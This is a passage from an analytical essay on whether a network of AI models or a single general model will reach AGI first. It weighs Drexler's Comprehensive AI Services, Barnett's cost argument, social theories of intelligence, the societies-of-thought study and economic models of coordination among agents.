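Fu and colleagues also used the same model in both roles, and that version scored 42.2%, so this result does not prove that two models contain more knowledge than one. Across four tests, using a different model as the partner added only 0.8 to 2 percentage points to what a model gained from its own cache. The fuser also has 478 million trainable weights, about as many as either model, so one could reasonably count three networks in this pair.

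Later versions relax the original method's requirements. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, point out that the original method needs both models to have the same context, which agents usually don't. Their much smaller adapter sends a summary of what the receiving model is missing. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) covers agents that each hold different private evidence, and its method beat both text and the original cache-to-cache method in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and model pairs. An agent can therefore keep a private memory while having an internal link to another agent. These links can also vary in how much they carry, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that sends the cache of just one layer.

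These links are more likely within a company than between companies. Liu notes that they require access to the internals of both models, and that text works better when different organizations have to cooperate or people have to check what the agents are doing.

### Models that split their own reasoning

The line also blurs when a single model learns to work like a group. In adaptive parallel reasoning, the model itself decides when to divide a problem among parallel threads. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a small model to do this in the number game Countdown. For example, a player who has to make 27 from 22, 26, 31 and 53, using each number once, could answer (53 − 31) / 22 + 26.

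The model starts in a parent thread. At any point it can issue a "spawn" command with a list of messages, and each message starts a child thread that runs the same model but sees only that message. The children search different branches at the same time. Each ends with a "join" command that returns a solution if it found one and leaves out the failed attempts, and then the parent continues. Training rewards a correct final answer and adjusts parent and children together. With room for about 4,000 tokens per thread, this model solved 83.4% of Countdown puzzles, compared with 60.0% for a model that searched in a single sequence. It was trained from scratch on Countdown alone, so the result is weak evidence about general reasoning.

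In *Divide-and-Conquer CoT*, Mahankali, Wen and Ma (2026) applied a similar idea to competition mathematics. Their model acts as a director that assigns subtasks to three workers, all with the same weights. It was about as accurate as the original model, and its longest chain of sequential tokens was 35–40% shorter. Each worker starts with everything the director has written so far, so its memory is only partly private. They trained the workers as well as the director, whereas Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator in its Kimi K2.5 system.

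*ThreadWeaver* (2025) treats all this branching as part of a single line of reasoning, unlike majority voting, in which complete attempts run separately and are combined only at the end. But whether a system counts as one model can depend on how it joins its threads. Xie and Lian (2026), in *Adaptive parallel reasoning*, explain that the Multiverse method joins its threads' KV caches, while ThreadWeaver joins the threads' text and has the model read it again. The second criterion would make Multiverse one model and ThreadWeaver a network, even though both use a single set of weights to do much the same job.

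The division into threads may also be fragile. Xie and Lian report that in a related project, Parallel-R1, the model went back to reasoning in sequence after its developers stopped rewarding it for working in parallel. If researchers are right that they have found several voices within one model's reasoning, a group-like process doesn't require separate threads.

### A matter of degree, or of purpose

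Some would conclude that the boundary between one model and many is a matter of degree, and Simon's work supports this view. He wrote that where to stop dividing a system is "somewhat arbitrary", and how many systems count as nearly decomposable depends on how small ε has to be. Cache links and parallel threads also fit this view, since a developer can transfer one layer of the cache or all of them, and can give a worker the whole context or a single message.

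This description seems right, but it doesn't settle which form of AGI came first. Deciding that requires a cutoff on the scale, and people could choose one afterwards to suit their side. There are also five scales, with no obvious way to decide how much shared weights should count relative to shared memory.

One can instead draw the boundary to suit the question being studied. Simon noted that biologists do this, treating a whole cell as the basic unit in one study and a protein molecule in another. The collective-first dispute is about where general capability comes from, so the useful questions are who trains the system and who can replace a part. Nobody can put a rival's expert into V4-Pro and expect it to work, because the gate and the other layers were trained with the experts already there. A company can much more easily replace one member of a text-based network with a competitor's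 model.

One objection is that the answer then depends on who is asking. OpenAI could replace GPT-5's reasoning model, but a ChatGPT user could not. Developers could also change the number of models without changing what a product does. OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to combine GPT-5's abilities in a single model, and users might hardly have noticed the difference. But the difference matters for the collective-first claim, which is about whether any single model had the whole range of abilities at the time.

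Drawing the line by purpose is therefore more useful here, provided people agree on the purpose before they look at the result. The simplest rule is to count models by separately trained sets of weights and agents by separate contexts. A jointly trained mixture-of-experts system is then one model, GPT-5's routed product is several, and an agent with its copies is one model running as many agents. The rule is harder to apply to two models joined by a fuser. They were trained separately, which suggests counting two, but replacing either one would generally mean training a new fuser.

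## The argument from cheap specialized services

People mostly want AI for particular jobs, and a system that does one job can cost far less than one that does everything. Drexler (2019) argued from this observation in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers would reach general capability by adding one service after another, without needing a general agent at any point. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services. A service here is a task that a system performs for a person or another program.

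### Drexler's argument

In outline, the argument is:

1. AI comes from research and development, which produces services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or steering a car.
2. AI is valuable for the tasks it performs, so developers build services wherever they pay.
3. Developing a new service is also a task, so AI can increasingly do that too and close the gaps in the collection.
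4. General intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities.
5. Therefore a collection of services that can extend itself is generally intelligent, and no general agent has to exist first.

The premises about how and why developers build AI fitted the field well in 2019. Translation, face recognition and Go each had its own network, and Drexler thought it would be surprising if one architecture were best for all three. He called generality "a challenge, not a default," and saw little benefit in a single system learning both organic chemistry and financial management, since neither helps much with the other.

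The argument depends mostly on the claim that service development can close the gaps in coverage. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of it. The system represents an incoming request as a list of numbers and looks for the service whose list is nearest. Online shops already recommended products this way in 2019, and the search can take milliseconds even with ten million entries.

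Suppose someone wants to grade the ripeness of mangoes from photographs, and no existing service does this. The request goes to a service that trains other services. That service might adapt a network that already grades apples. Grading the first mango takes a long time because the new service needs data and computation for training, but grading later ones takes little time or computation. If adaptation fails, the request can go to still broader services that do AI research, such as searching for new architectures and training methods.

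A collection of specialized services can learn, unlike a fixed directory of experts, but only to the extent that it does its own development work. Drexler argued that AI will gradually automate AI research because it will gradually automate human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks. He still expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

A second difficulty with using Drexler's argument to support the collective-first claim is that the "AGI agent" he thought unnecessary is an autonomous system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. A single model that does whatever task it receives is not that kind of agent. One of Drexler's examples is a translation service that knows psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because such knowledge improves translation. If one model with that much knowledge performed every service, Drexler could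 be right that general capability doesn't require an AGI agent, but the collective-first claim would still be false.

### Would an integrated system do better?

Several reviewers objected in 2019 that integrated systems would outcompete collections of services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) gave the essay itself as an example of a task that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to maintain and revise an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He couldn't see how one service could maintain that impression while another wrote the essay.

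Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same cognitive faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it's probably more efficient to build those faculties once, especially if the resulting system can learn new tasks quickly, so that nobody has to keep training new services. He had no objection to modules in general, but he objected to people having to specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the rest, because training can find better arrangements that nobody understands.

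Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, drew a similar lesson from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had beaten systems assembled from hand-designed parts, and the same seemed to be happening in robotics. He therefore expected a single AGI agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one.

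Yet both Shah and Ngo expected services to come first. Shah reasoned that structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computation. Ngo thought AI services might well replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before a single superhuman AGI existed. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding law as they do. Their objection is therefore compatible with the collective-first claim, which is only about order. The claim would be false only if an integrated system arrived before the collection was complete.

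Specialized services may struggle with tasks that have few precedents to train on. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle such problems with common sense, which presumably comes from understanding thousands of different domains. According to Alexander, Drexler answers that a system with this kind of broad understanding would still be a service.

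In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai raised the same problem about a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. If this requires a general-purpose reasoner, he wrote, that reasoner could replace many of the narrow services, and the world would already have moved past the stage that Drexler describes. Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how such services would work, only a general expectation that AI would manage increasingly complex tasks in particular domains. Dai's point about the order of events seems right to me, or at least hard to answer, because the last tasks that the collection of services can't do are likely to be those for which narrow training works worst.

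### Barnett's reply

Four years after the report, the researcher Matthew Barnett thought that it had missed the most important development in AI, the foundation model. A company trains such a model once on very broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks at little extra cost. Barnett took Drexler to mean that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task, with as little computation as the task allowed. Automation would then spread from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. Barnett conceded that Drexler may not have meant this.

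Training each model from scratch is tolerable when training takes little compute, as it mostly did in 2018. It becomes very wasteful when adequate performance takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, because much of each new model's training repeats what other models have already learned.

Barnett asked readers to suppose that automating each task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks and wait until economic growth made the rest affordable. He then supposed instead that a general model costs $999 billion and that adapting it to any one task costs another $1 billion. Automating the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but automating the second would cost only $1 billion more.

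| Tasks automated | Separate specialists | General model with adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

In the second world, AI goes quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. Specialists still exist, because a general model costs more to run, but they come after the general model. Companies make them by adapting it to a task and compressing it as far as the task allows. Translation may need only a small model, while a chief executive's job may need a fully general one. Since only a few companies can afford to train the best general models, most specialists would be derived from a handful of models.

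The example is more favourable to the general model than it needs to be, since it assumes that a general model costs slightly less than a single specialist. Let s be the cost of a specialist trained from scratch, F the cost of the general model, c the cost of each adaptation and N the number of tasks that AGI has to cover. The general model is the cheaper way to get there if

$$F + Nc < Ns$$

With Barnett's values for F and c and a threshold of 1,000 tasks, specialists cost less in total than the general model only if each costs under about $2 billion, roughly a five-hundredth of the general model's price. Some narrow systems may well be that cheap, but AGI also has to cover work such as giving legal advice and running a project, which draws on broad knowledge of language and the world. A specialist trained from scratch for such work would have to learn most of the knowledge that makes the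 general model expensive.

Drexler's best response would be that automated research keeps making new services cheaper, which lowers s. This could happen, but the same research would presumably make general models cheaper too.

### How cheap is each further task?

Barnett's conclusion depends on c being small, and some of his later work casts doubt on that. In June 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil wrote in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that developers were still painstakingly tuning models on narrow tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. They added that the resulting skills deteriorated quickly in situations outside the training.

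As a remedy, they propose far more training on a much wider variety of tasks. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which they equate to six years of continuous human work. They estimate that developers would need around 10,000 years' worth of tasks to use as much computation for reinforcement learning as for a frontier model's initial training. They expect models trained at that scale to adapt to entirely new tasks from a few examples, as GPT-3 did with language tasks in 2020. Their company builds environments for this kind of training, so it would benefit if they were right.

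If each adaptation stays expensive, the result is between Drexler's picture and Barnett's. Suppose an adaptation costs $500 billion instead of $1 billion. A thousand tasks would then cost about $501 trillion, still only half the price of separate specialists. But general capability would arrive gradually, as companies added skills one at a time to descendants of the same model. For a while, the descendants together might cover more tasks than any one of them.

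Barnett allowed for a gradual version. Each GPT model was more general than the last, and he expected this to continue. He guessed that a model able to automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. Models in that range are broad but still short of AGI, so a network of them could reach the threshold first. That network would consist of different generalists or copies of one, though, rather than the narrow specialists that the argument from cheap services seems to imply.

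### Drexler's update

After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Drexler reviewed his report, which had appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He acknowledged that the technology had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but one general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions.

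He still thought his abstract model fitted the facts quite well. Developers were making general models cheaper and more reliable by adapting them to particular tasks with further training and prompts. He now said that general capability makes specialization easier. He also expected the best general applications to use several models, with the most versatile services interpreting what people want and coordinating the rest.

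He conceded that language models suggested general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He also conceded that the models had significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument that putting all capabilities into a single system would be needlessly complex.

These concessions matter more for whether general models or specialist networks come first than for his report as a whole. His framework survived because it described what AI systems do for clients and left open what was inside them. But if general models come first and make specialists easy to produce, the network gets its breadth from a general model, as the generalist-first claim predicts.

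### What cheapness explains

Tomašev and colleagues make an economic argument that doesn't require anyone to train specialists from scratch. They start from scarcity and dispersed knowledge, the idea that no central planner knows what everybody needs. A frontier model is far too expensive for most tasks, they argue, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This demand creates many specialized agents, along with routers and other systems that send each task to a suitable one. They think specialists might keep a slight price advantage even if frontier models became much cheaper.

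The argument is plausible as an account of what businesses will buy. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, reports that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Most of an agent's calls to a model are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a date or filling in a form, so a small model can often handle them. The saving is less certain for a whole business, because a specialist's server may stand idle while a shared general model stays busy. The paper leaves that question open.

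But the paper's method for producing specialists starts with a general model. A developer first runs an agent on a large general model and records its calls. Software sorts these calls into recurring kinds of task. The developer then picks a small model for each kind and trains it on the records, typically 10,000 to 100,000 examples, sometimes by having it imitate the large model's answers. Each specialist takes over work the general model was already doing, so the network becomes cheaper but doesn't gain a capability.

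A network of such specialists could reach AGI first only if some of them did necessary work that no single general model could do. This is possible. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* cites a Salesforce model with 8 billion weights that beat the much larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. If enough specialists surpassed the generalists in different fields, the group could reach AGI before any one model did. But that argument depends on complementary skills, and it would work just as well if the specialists were expensive.

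Developers can also put the specialists' skills back into one model, as DeepSeek did with V4. For a patchwork of specialists to reach AGI first, it would then have to do so after the specialists are trained but before they are combined. Developers have a reason to keep using specialists after that, because they cost less to run, but by then the general model has their skills too.

Low prices could more directly affect whether a network or a single model reaches AGI first if the definition of AGI includes cost, as the milestone in the surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues does. A general model that could do every task would not meet such a definition if it cost more than people for routine work, while a network that sent that work to cheaper agents might. The cheaper agents wouldn't need to be specialists, though, since smaller general models could do the same work.

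## The argument that intelligence has always been social

Another argument for the collective-first claim holds that past jumps in intelligence came from new forms of cooperation, so the next one should come from cooperation among many AI agents and people. Evans and colleagues made this case in March 2026 and called the usual picture of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong". Bratton and colleagues made it again in September, in their essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute. They trace the pattern from multicellular life to human culture and write that the next intelligence explosion "will be no different".

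### Earlier jumps in intelligence

Evans and colleagues argue that each jump in intelligence created a larger thinking unit without upgrading the individuals in it. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let each generation build on what earlier ones knew, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Later, writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the economy, and write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They see large language models as continuing the series because the models learn from the written record of this cooperation.

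*AI Is Evolving*, an earlier essay by Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, gives the biological half of the argument. In a major evolutionary transition, organisms that used to live independently combine into something larger and lose the ability to live apart. Bacteria and archaea, both simple cells, combined into complex cells, which later combined into multicellular organisms. The essay suggests that modern city dwellers have gone through something similar, since few of them could survive alone in the woods.

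The history supports the conclusion less strongly than it first appears. *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026) points out that biologists still don't know in what order complex cells acquired their features. In some theories, a partnership with energy-producing bacteria came early and made the later complexity possible. In others, the host cell was already fairly complex when the partnership began. Cooperation may therefore have been a cause of the increase in complexity or partly a result of it.

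The primate evidence is a bigger problem for this argument. Primate species with larger groups have larger brains, which is standard evidence that primate intelligence has social origins, but a larger brain improves the individual. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika cite this correlation and describe a feedback loop in which people could form larger societies only because their brains had grown enough to model one another. If that's right, individuals and groups improved together, and the primate case gives no reason to expect progress from groups alone.

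Writing and law are better examples, because they made societies more capable without any change in the brain. But like a company's employees, the people in those societies were already generally intelligent. The grain system could do only one task, though no scribe could have done it alone. These cases fit the stage after AGI better than its first arrival. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), another essay for the DeepMind Institute, lists agent coordination as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The other three are larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, and AI that improves itself.

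### Minsky's Society of Mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, proposed in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* that a single mind is itself a society. In his account, a mind consists of many small agents that produce true intelligence when joined in the right way. *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) quotes him as saying that each agent does "some simple thing that needs no mind or thought at all". Minsky insisted that the parts be mindless because explaining the mind in terms of smaller minds would be circular.

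Minsky's theory is a precedent for the specialist version of the collective-first claim, since it explains general intelligence as the product of parts that have none. But his agents are mindless parts that develop together inside one head, whereas today's agents include language models that can each discuss medicine and write code.

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika apply his idea to the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Its areas handle different tasks, such as vision, touch and reading, but they seem to start with the same learning method and specialize through experience. People invented writing too recently for a reading area to have evolved, so it must develop through learning. The essay compares each area to a human expert who has learned a field. This is a good argument that general intelligence involves specialization. It also suggests that the specialists can come from one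 general learner, which is roughly what happens when a developer trains a single large network on many kinds of data.

### The societies-of-thought study

The most direct evidence Evans and colleagues offer is an experiment on language models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and four ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and science. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had learned through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Evans and Agüera y Arcas are among the study's five authors.

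Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the reasoning and counted four conversational behaviours:

- asking a question and answering it
- shifting to another perspective
- disagreeing with an earlier idea
- reconciling two conflicting ideas

The comparison held the problem and the length of the reasoning constant. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain a question and answer than that of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. For QwQ-32B and its chat counterpart, the gaps were 46 and 38 points. The chat models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion weights and all had low rates of both, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

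The judging model estimated how many perspectives a piece of reasoning contained. It filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, described that perspective's expertise, and assigned every token to one of them. It found five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's work on a chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. On a task to rewrite a single sentence, it found seven perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and one in DeepSeek-V3's.

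Kim and colleagues checked this method on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This accuracy is decent, but every debate had at least two speakers, so the check can't show whether the judge would also detect several voices in one person thinking aloud, who might also say things like "wait, that can't be right".

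The team also intervened directly in a model with 8 billion weights, derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern in its internal activations that goes with surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model solved 1,024 Countdown number puzzles. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. All four conversational behaviours increased and decreased with the pattern.

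It's less clear that conversation caused the improvement. The stronger pattern also led the model to check its results about six more times per puzzle, which a solitary thinker can do too. In the study's statistical model, checking and similar strategies account for a little over a fifth of the gain. The rest is a direct effect of the intervention, which might come from the conversational style or from something unmeasured.

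In another experiment, the team trained a model with 3 billion weights on Countdown, rewarding it for correct answers and proper formatting but not for dialogue. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. Questions and contradictions became more frequent in the model's output, but reconciliation of conflicting views hardly increased.

Finally, they gave some models worked solutions written as dialogues and others solutions to the same problems written as monologues, then trained both groups with the same reinforcement learning. After 40 steps, the dialogue group reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue group 28%. With a different base model the gap was larger, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. Practice with Countdown dialogues also sped up later training on a very different task, telling true political headlines from fabricated ones. But the first base model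 eventually caught up without any such preparation, so in that case the dialogues mainly saved training time.

Evans and colleagues go further than these results allow when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of frontier reasoning models on hard tasks. The evidence about DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B is correlational. The interventions used models with 3 billion or 8 billion weights, on arithmetic puzzles and political headlines.

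### A society inside one model

Even if Kim and colleagues are right about everything, all the voices they found share one set of weights and one context, so by the counting rule adopted earlier they belong to one model and one agent. The study would show that diverse perspectives improve reasoning and that a single model can supply them. A generalist-first researcher could cite it just as readily, because if rewarding correct answers is enough to make a model produce its own critic, developers have less reason to add a second agent for that role.

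An experiment would support the case for networks only if it compared several separate agents with one model that conducts the same debate internally, using the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues didn't run that comparison. They also decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. In some cases the difference may lie only in the description. Ananthaswamy reports a proof by researchers in Canada and Germany that simple agents, such as bees, that follow simple rules are mathematically equivalent to one large agent that acts in many environments in parallel.

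Evans and colleagues would probably deny that a single model is an alternative to a society. They believe that intelligence is social at every scale, and they imagine a voice inside one model that meets a hard subproblem and starts a smaller society to solve it. This may be a good theory of intelligence, but under it any AGI would count as a society, including a single model that a company trained in its own data centre. The theory therefore fits equally well whether a network or a single model comes first, so it isn't a reason to expect the network first.

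### Why people work in groups

The analogy with human history has another weakness. People work in groups partly because they can't enlarge, copy or merge their brains. If a cardiologist and a neurologist want to combine their knowledge, they have to talk to each other, or one has to spend years retraining. But a company can train one model on both doctors' textbooks and case notes, build a larger one if the first lacks capacity, and copy the result as often as it likes. DeepSeek did much the same with V4.

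Agüera y Arcas and Manyika's own essay contains some of the best evidence for this objection. They accept that, to a first approximation, bigger models are smarter, and say that training on the output of huge numbers of people has already given language models more breadth than any one person has. One of their examples is Humanity's Last Exam, a test that nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields designed to be too hard for AI. A classicist might translate its Roman tombstone inscription and an ornithologist might answer its question about hummingbird tendons, but Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suspect that the median person would score close to zero. The leading models of the time scored only between 3.3% and 18.8%, but each was answering questions from many experts' fields.

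A model benefits from the cooperation of the people who produced the knowledge it was trained on. They needed a society to produce that knowledge, but that doesn't mean the model needs one to use it.

Some reasons for working in groups would still apply to a much larger model. Its context would be limited, and it would lose what it learned during a task once that left the context, because the weights don't change. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika compare this to amnesia, though they mention methods that compress older material so that more fits. They also argue that anyone can learn only so much from the internet, and that beyond that, people learn by acting and by dealing with others. Much of the knowledge in a hospital or law firm is private. A single agent also can't be present in every institution at once or represent both sides in a lawsuit.

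These are good reasons to expect many agents, but weaker reasons to expect many models. One company could give every hospital a copy of the same model and let each copy read that hospital's records. Evans and colleagues say a courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. If so, copies of one capable model could fill many roles.

The limits on private information and presence also apply to people. A person can't read most institutions' records and can be in only one place, but human competence is still the standard for AGI. A single model could meet that standard without overcoming either limit.

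The limit on memory is more serious, because a person in a new job keeps learning for months. Bratton and colleagues may have an answer, since according to Neely they expect a network's collective intelligence to lie in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". A network could then learn as a bureaucracy does, by revising its procedures while its members stay the same. This seems plausible, but a single agent can also keep a file of procedures and revise it, so the argument is more about good scaffolds than about the number of agents.

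The case for networks would be stronger if models kept learning after their release, as Agüera y Arcas and Manyika hope they will. A hospital's copy of a model and a law firm's copy would gradually become different models. If their owners refused to share data, nobody could easily combine the two, and together they might have abilities that no single model had. Such a network could reach AGI first if general competence required experience from many private places. That requirement seems doubtful, since each person becomes generally competent with the experience of one life.

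## Complementary skills and the cost of coordination

Two models can differ even without private experience, because developers train them on different data and for different work. If one is strong where the other is weak, a well-chosen pair might cover a range of tasks that neither covers alone. This is probably the most direct reason to expect a network to reach AGI first. It requires that the models have different weaknesses, not just that each has some, and that they gain more by pooling their skills than they lose by coordinating.

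Imas and colleagues include both requirements in their economic model of firms. They stress that its results are not forecasts and call the formula in their main example a little ad hoc. The model is still useful here because it precisely defines complementary skills and coordination, which the patchwork AGI hypothesis describes only informally.

### A coder and a writer

Suppose a job needs both code and documentation. A coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. Imas and colleagues measure competence by the harmonic mean of the two skills:

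$$L = \frac{2}{1/y_1 + 1/y_2}$$

Here y₁ is skill in coding and y₂ is skill in writing. The coder, with skills of 9 and 1, scores 2 / (1/9 + 1) = 1.8. This is well below the ordinary average of 5 because the harmonic mean gives far more weight to the weaker skill, on the reasoning that a job goes only as well as its worst part. The writer, with skills of 1 and 9, also scores 1.8. Together they average 5 in each skill, so their harmonic mean is 5. The pair is nearly three times as competent as either member, without either having learned anything.

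The *capability envelope* of a group is the set of all average skill profiles that teams drawn from it can have. If each member is a point on a graph, the envelope is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For the coder and the writer, it is the straight line between (9, 1) and (1, 9). A team with two coders for every writer has an average profile of about (6.3, 3.7), which is on that line, and a competence of 4.6, a little below the balanced team's.

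Copies of one model all occupy the same point, so they add nothing to the envelope. The average of a thousand coders is still (9, 1), and their competence is still 1.8. Giving the copies different instructions doesn't help much. Different prompts may bring out different skills, but a developer could get the same range from a single agent by giving it those prompts one after the other.

The averages matter for the collective-first claim because they can reverse the result of the earlier example, in which AGI required a 7 in law, mathematics and writing. The three specialists passed when each task went to the strongest member, but they average only 4.3 in each field, so they fail by this measure. The two mixed generalists average 7, 7 and 8 and just pass. With one specialist per field, the average also falls as the number of fields grows. Ten specialists, each with a 9 in a different field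 and a 1 in the other nine, average 1.8 in every field.

Averaging arguably understates the team's ability, because it counts the mathematician's bad legal work, which a competent orchestrator would never request. The best score in each field is the right measure if tasks separate cleanly and always reach the right member, but the average is more accurate if every member has to deal with every part of a job. The specialist version of the claim therefore requires near-perfect routing, while the mixed-generalist version can hold under either measure.

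None of this shows that real models have different weaknesses. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models' weaknesses probably overlap a good deal. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 and early 2026 in which models got 67% on self-contained professional tasks but 24% on workflows with many steps. Newer models do better, but if every model is weak at long workflows, choosing different models for the network won't fix that.

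### The best size for a group

The other half of the model concerns coordination, which Imas and colleagues treat as a separate capability, y. It covers whatever makes an agent easier to work with, such as clear communication and an understanding of shared norms. In a group of m workers, output per worker is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y} \times \frac{1}{1+m}$$

The first factor is the group's competence. The second is the benefit of dividing the work, which grows quickly in small groups and then levels off. The third is what workers gain by building on one another's output, and the last is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues.

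The last two factors combine into (1 + m) to the power y − 1, which shrinks as the group grows if y is below 1. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the size at which output per worker peaks:

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1$$

With y = 0.75, the example's value for coders and writers, the best group size is 6. With y = 0.97 it is about 57, and with y = 0.99 it would be 174. More competent workers produce more at every size, but only better coordination makes a larger group worthwhile, because competence does not appear in the formula for the best size.

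The table compares several groups with y = 0.75. The two rows for generalists apply the same formula to an imaginary worker with a 5 in both skills.

| Group | Average skills | Competence | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coder | (9, 1) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 coders | (9, 1) | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 12 coders | (9, 1) | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 coders and 3 writers | (5, 5) | 5 | 13.8 |
| 1 generalist | (5, 5) | 5 | 10.1 |
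| 6 generalists | (5, 5) | 5 | 13.8 |

In a team of six identical coders, each produces more than a coder working alone, so copies can benefit from working together even though their envelope is a single point. Mixing coders with writers produces a much larger gain. But a team of mediocre generalists does exactly as well as the mixed team, and a lone generalist with 7 in both skills would produce slightly more than the average worker on either team. Measured by output per worker, a single model can make the mixture unnecessary without matching each specialist in its own field.

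If y is above 1, output per worker keeps rising with size, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call such agents supercooperative. In a large enough market, one giant firm made up of AI agents takes over nearly all production, even if the agents are only modestly skilled. If y is exactly 1, output per worker still rises with size but approaches a ceiling of about 5.75 times the group's competence.

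Enough supercooperative copies could produce any amount of output, but output in the model is only a quantity, and many bad legal opinions can't substitute for a good one. Copies that lack a skill needed for AGI would still lack it at any value of y, so this doesn't rescue the copies version.

The example also includes two coordinators, who score 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. Alone, they would produce less than 5 units between them. When they join the twelve coders and writers, total output rises from 165.3 to 182.0. This is encouraging for a network of specialists because it suggests that an agent can organize work it can't do. However, the example assumes that coordination is independent of other skills, so it isn't evidence that an orchestrator who knows nothing about code can manage coders.

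### What coordination costs in practice

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, report on a Google study that measured the effects of coordination directly. The researchers tested 180 configurations of agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- independent agents that work in parallel and combine their results only at the end
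- a centralized group in which an orchestrator delegates tasks and combines the results
- a decentralized group whose members talk directly to one another
- a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct communication

The tests covered financial analysis, web browsing, planning and tool use. On financial analysis, centralized groups did 80.9% better than a single agent, a relative gain that would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. The task divides well because one agent can study revenue while another studies costs and a third compares the market. Tomašev and colleagues introduce their hypothesis with a four-agent financial analysis, which is therefore close to the most favourable case for groups of agents.

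On PlanCraft, a planning test that requires strictly sequential reasoning, every kind of group did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim and Liu think communication broke up the reasoning and used effort the agents needed for the task. Coordination overhead was also disproportionately higher on tasks that required many tools, such as coding with 16 or more tools.

The groups in this study differed in how their members communicated, not in what they knew. The gain on financial analysis is therefore evidence for dividing labour, which identical agents can also do, but it is little evidence about complementary skills. The losses on planning are more informative about mixed groups, because these would have to communicate at least as much as uniform ones.

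A well-designed network would use a single agent wherever a group performs worse. Kim and Liu fitted a statistical model that predicts performance from features such as how many tools a task needs and how easily it divides. The model explains about half of the variation in performance (R² = 0.513) and picks the best arrangement for 87% of configurations not used to fit it. A network using this model could give sequential tasks to one agent and avoid most of the losses, but on those tasks it would be only as good as its best member. AGI has to do long sequential work as well as work that divides easily, so at least one model would have to reach the threshold for sequential work by itself.

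Independent agents also amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, because no component checked for them before the end. An orchestrator reduced this factor to 4.4 by catching some errors earlier. This safer arrangement depends more on a component that can recognize mistakes outside its own field.

### Falling returns to discussion

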